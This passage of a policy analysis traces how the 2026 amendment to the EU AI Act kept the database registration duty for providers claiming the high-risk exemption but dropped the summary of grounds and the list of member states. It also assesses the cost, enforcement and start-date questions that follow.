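The member states' governments negotiate on drafts by the country that holds the Council's presidency, which was Cyprus in the first half of 2026. The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* of 12 February 2026 already keeps the registration duty. In recital 9, the Presidency calls registration "crucial", as Parliament's committees later did, and proposes only to "streamline" the content of Section B. The data protection bodies' opinion of 20 January may have influenced this draft, but the February letter from civil society groups came too late to have had much influence.

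Twenty-one governments then sent written comments. Seven of them make general remarks at the start of the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), and none of these remarks mentions registration. The remarks are mostly about the timetable for the high-risk rules and a Spanish proposal to ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes. Finland, for example, opposed any additions that would push adoption closer to August. The Presidency did not change its position on registration after the consultation, since recital 9 is practically the same in the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) of 5 March. The governments' permanent representatives agreed the Council's negotiating mandate on 13 March.

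In Parliament, the two lead committees voted on 18 March and the plenary confirmed their position on 26 March, the day of the first trilogue. (A Council note dates the plenary vote to 25 March, but also places the trilogue of 26 March "shortly after" it.)

That note, the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dates from 17 April. Its four-column table sets out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's mandate, the Council's mandate and the draft agreement. The two mandates have the same recital on registration. The table gives "EP Mandate" as the origin of the agreed text, but this probably only records which column the officials copied. The Presidency had circulated the same sentences five weeks before Parliament's committees voted, so Parliament most likely took them from the Council. If so, the reasons in the committees' report originally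 came from the Council.

The recital does not name the items to remove, so it does not show which institution chose items 7 and 9.

### What remained for the trilogue

By 17 April, officials had provisionally agreed on the recital and dropped two of the Commission's amendments, the rewritten Article 6(4) and the deletion of Article 49(2). Parliament's column marks both as deleted. The Council's column still shows the Commission's wording, but the Council's own recital keeps the duty to register, so the strike-through marks are probably missing from the published copy.

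Registration was not among the five issues that the Presidency listed for the second trilogue on 28 April. Those were:

- the ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material;
- the treatment of AI in products that already have their own safety laws;
- the powers of the Commission's AI Office;
- the deadline for marking AI-generated content; and
- the date by which countries must set up test environments for AI.

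Parliament and Council therefore never had a major dispute over whether to keep the registration duty. Any bargaining over it took place within each institution or among officials.

Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The presidents of both institutions signed the law on 8 July, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules for Annex III systems would otherwise have started to apply.

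### What an entry now contains

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) leaves Article 49 and the paragraphs of Article 6 on the exemption and the written assessment unchanged. Its Article 1(42) deletes only items 7 and 9 of Annex VIII, Section B, whereas the Commission had wanted to delete the whole section.

The table compares the three versions. The last column shows the current requirements for exempted police and border systems, which providers register in the restricted section of the database.

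| Item in the entry | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law | Final law: police and border systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Provider's name and contact details | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Details of anyone submitting on its behalf | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Details of its authorised representative, if any | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. System's trade name and other references | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
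| 5. Intended purpose | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Condition for the exemption | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7. Summary of the grounds | Yes | No | No | No |
| 8. Status, such as on the market or recalled | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9. Member states where it is available | Yes | No | No | No |

The legislators give their reasons in recital 22, which closely follows the Presidency's February draft. They want a cheaper, "more proportionate" duty without weakening the Act's protection, and they note that the written assessment is still required. They do not explain why they chose these two items.

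The saving is probably tiny. The Commission had estimated that abolishing registration would save €148,500 a year. If all nine items took equal time, dropping two would save about €33,000 across the EU, or €22 per company. Item 7 probably took longer than the others because the provider had to summarise an argument, which would make the saving larger. But part of the Commission's estimate covers reading the rules and registering the company, which providers still have to do.

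### What the two deletions cost

Without item 7, an authority can no longer compare providers' reasons by reading the database. To learn how 20 vendors of recruitment software justify their exemptions, it must make 20 requests. Researchers and competitors have no right to make such requests. Some summaries would no doubt have been bland, but even a bland one commits the provider to an explanation that others can check against its advertising.

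The loss of item 9 has attracted less attention but may matter as much to national authorities. The database still shows the provider's address but no longer shows where the system is on sale. An authority in Portugal that finds an exempted credit tool from a French company cannot tell from the entry whether any Portuguese bank could buy it. The comparison between countries that the signatories of the February letter had in mind also becomes harder. Anyone can still count exemptions by the provider's home country, but that count is a poor guide to where people encounter the systems.

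The practical case for deleting item 9 is stronger than the case for deleting item 7. Under item 9, a provider would have had to update its entry whenever it entered a new national market, and software sold online may be available everywhere from the first day. The summary of grounds in item 7 would rarely have needed updating, and the provider already had the material in its written assessment.

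Entries for exempted police and border systems lose only item 9, since they never included item 7. Nobody carried the change through the whole Act, so Article 49(4) still refers to item 9. This should do no harm, because a provider cannot fill in a field that the annex no longer contains.

### Other amendments that affect exempted systems

Under the new Article 77, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the market surveillance authority for documents created or kept under the Act if they need them for their work. Where necessary, the authority must obtain the documents from the provider "without undue delay". An equality body that notices a suspicious entry could probably get the provider's written assessment this way, and with it the grounds that are no longer public. It can no longer use the AI Act to demand the assessment directly from the provider, a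 change the Commission had proposed, but recital 36 preserves any such power it has under other laws.

The amendments also raise the possible fine for some providers that fail to register. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems, with some exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts:

- systems built on a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind chatbots, where the same company or group developed both the model and the system; and
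- systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that are one themselves.

For these systems, Article 75c extends the ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover to infringements of any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) does not list, such as the registration duty in Article 49(2). If a company builds a CV tool on its own language model, claims the exemption and does not register, the AI Office could fine it up to that ceiling. A competitor that builds the same tool on another company's model would face only the penalty that national law sets for failing to register.

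National authorities that suspect an infringement by a provider under the AI Office's supervision can ask the Office to look into it. They must give "well-founded and sufficient reasons", and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The shorter registration entry no longer contains an explanation that an authority could challenge, which makes such a request harder to prepare.

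### How others judged the result

EDRi, which had campaigned against the deletion, concluded in June 2026 that the legislators had saved the duty but weakened it. The legislators present the shorter entry as a better balance. On the day of its vote, the European Parliament described the whole package as helping companies "while maintaining the law's main provisions and risk-based approach".

Others thought the package did too little for companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, a post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo is judging the whole package, but the criticism also fits the registration duty from a provider's point of view, since the only change to that duty is a shorter form.

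EDRi's description is more accurate than the legislators' claim that the change does not undermine protection. Authorities can still find exempted systems in the database, which is what the data protection bodies mainly wanted. But the public can no longer see why a provider judged its system not high-risk, and the expected savings are too small to make a strong case for removing that information.

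### When the duty starts to apply

The amended Act does not give a separate date for the registration duty. Article 113, which sets the Act's timetable, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk under Annex III. Section 1 includes Article 6, which contains the exemption and the written assessment. The registration duty is in Article 49, which is part of Section 5, and Article 113 does not postpone that section. The duty may therefore have applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, or it may start only in December 2027.

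Several points favour August 2026:

- The legislators postponed particular sections and left out the one that contains registration. The 2024 version of Article 113 had delayed the rules for AI in regulated products together with "the corresponding obligations" elsewhere in the Act, but the new version has no such phrase.
- Article 113 delays Sections 1 to 3 only for systems "classified as high-risk". Read literally, this does not cover exempted systems, which are by definition not high-risk.
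- One of the main reasons for the delay, in recital 40, is that technical standards are late. Nobody needs a technical standard to fill in a database entry.

The argument for December 2027 is that the duty to register depends on the exemption in Article 6(3), which has no purpose until the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk applies. If the duty applied earlier, a provider would have to register its exemption from requirements that nobody yet has to meet, while a competitor could sell a plainly high-risk system without meeting them. The legislators also excluded Article 6(5), on the Commission's guidelines, from the delay, but not Article 6(4), which requires the written assessment and refers to registration.

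The later date is more convincing, because the earlier one separates the registration duty from the decision that triggers it. But the wording leaves enough doubt that a cautious provider might still register before December 2027. The Commission estimates that registering would cost the provider about €100.

The date also affects which systems ever appear in the database. Providers must register a system before they place it on the market, so one that first goes on sale before the duty applies may never need an entry. If the duty starts in December 2027, that could exempt 16 months of new systems that would have needed an entry under the earlier date.

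Many providers of older systems will not need the exemption. Under the amended Article 111, the Act's rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, selling one unit before then also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that launches a tool for ranking applicants in mid-2027 could therefore keep selling the unchanged version to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements or claiming an exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The database will therefore probably give a very incomplete picture of exempted systems in its first years, even if every provider follows the rules.

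### Whether providers can register yet

The database was not publicly available when Peljto and colleagues did their audit in early 2026. The amending law does not change Article 71, which requires the Commission to set up and maintain the database, and does not set a new opening date. If the duty to register has applied since August 2026, any delay in opening the database would leave providers unable to comply, and an authority could hardly penalise them for that. If the duty starts in December 2027, the Commission has until then to prepare the database for exempted systems.
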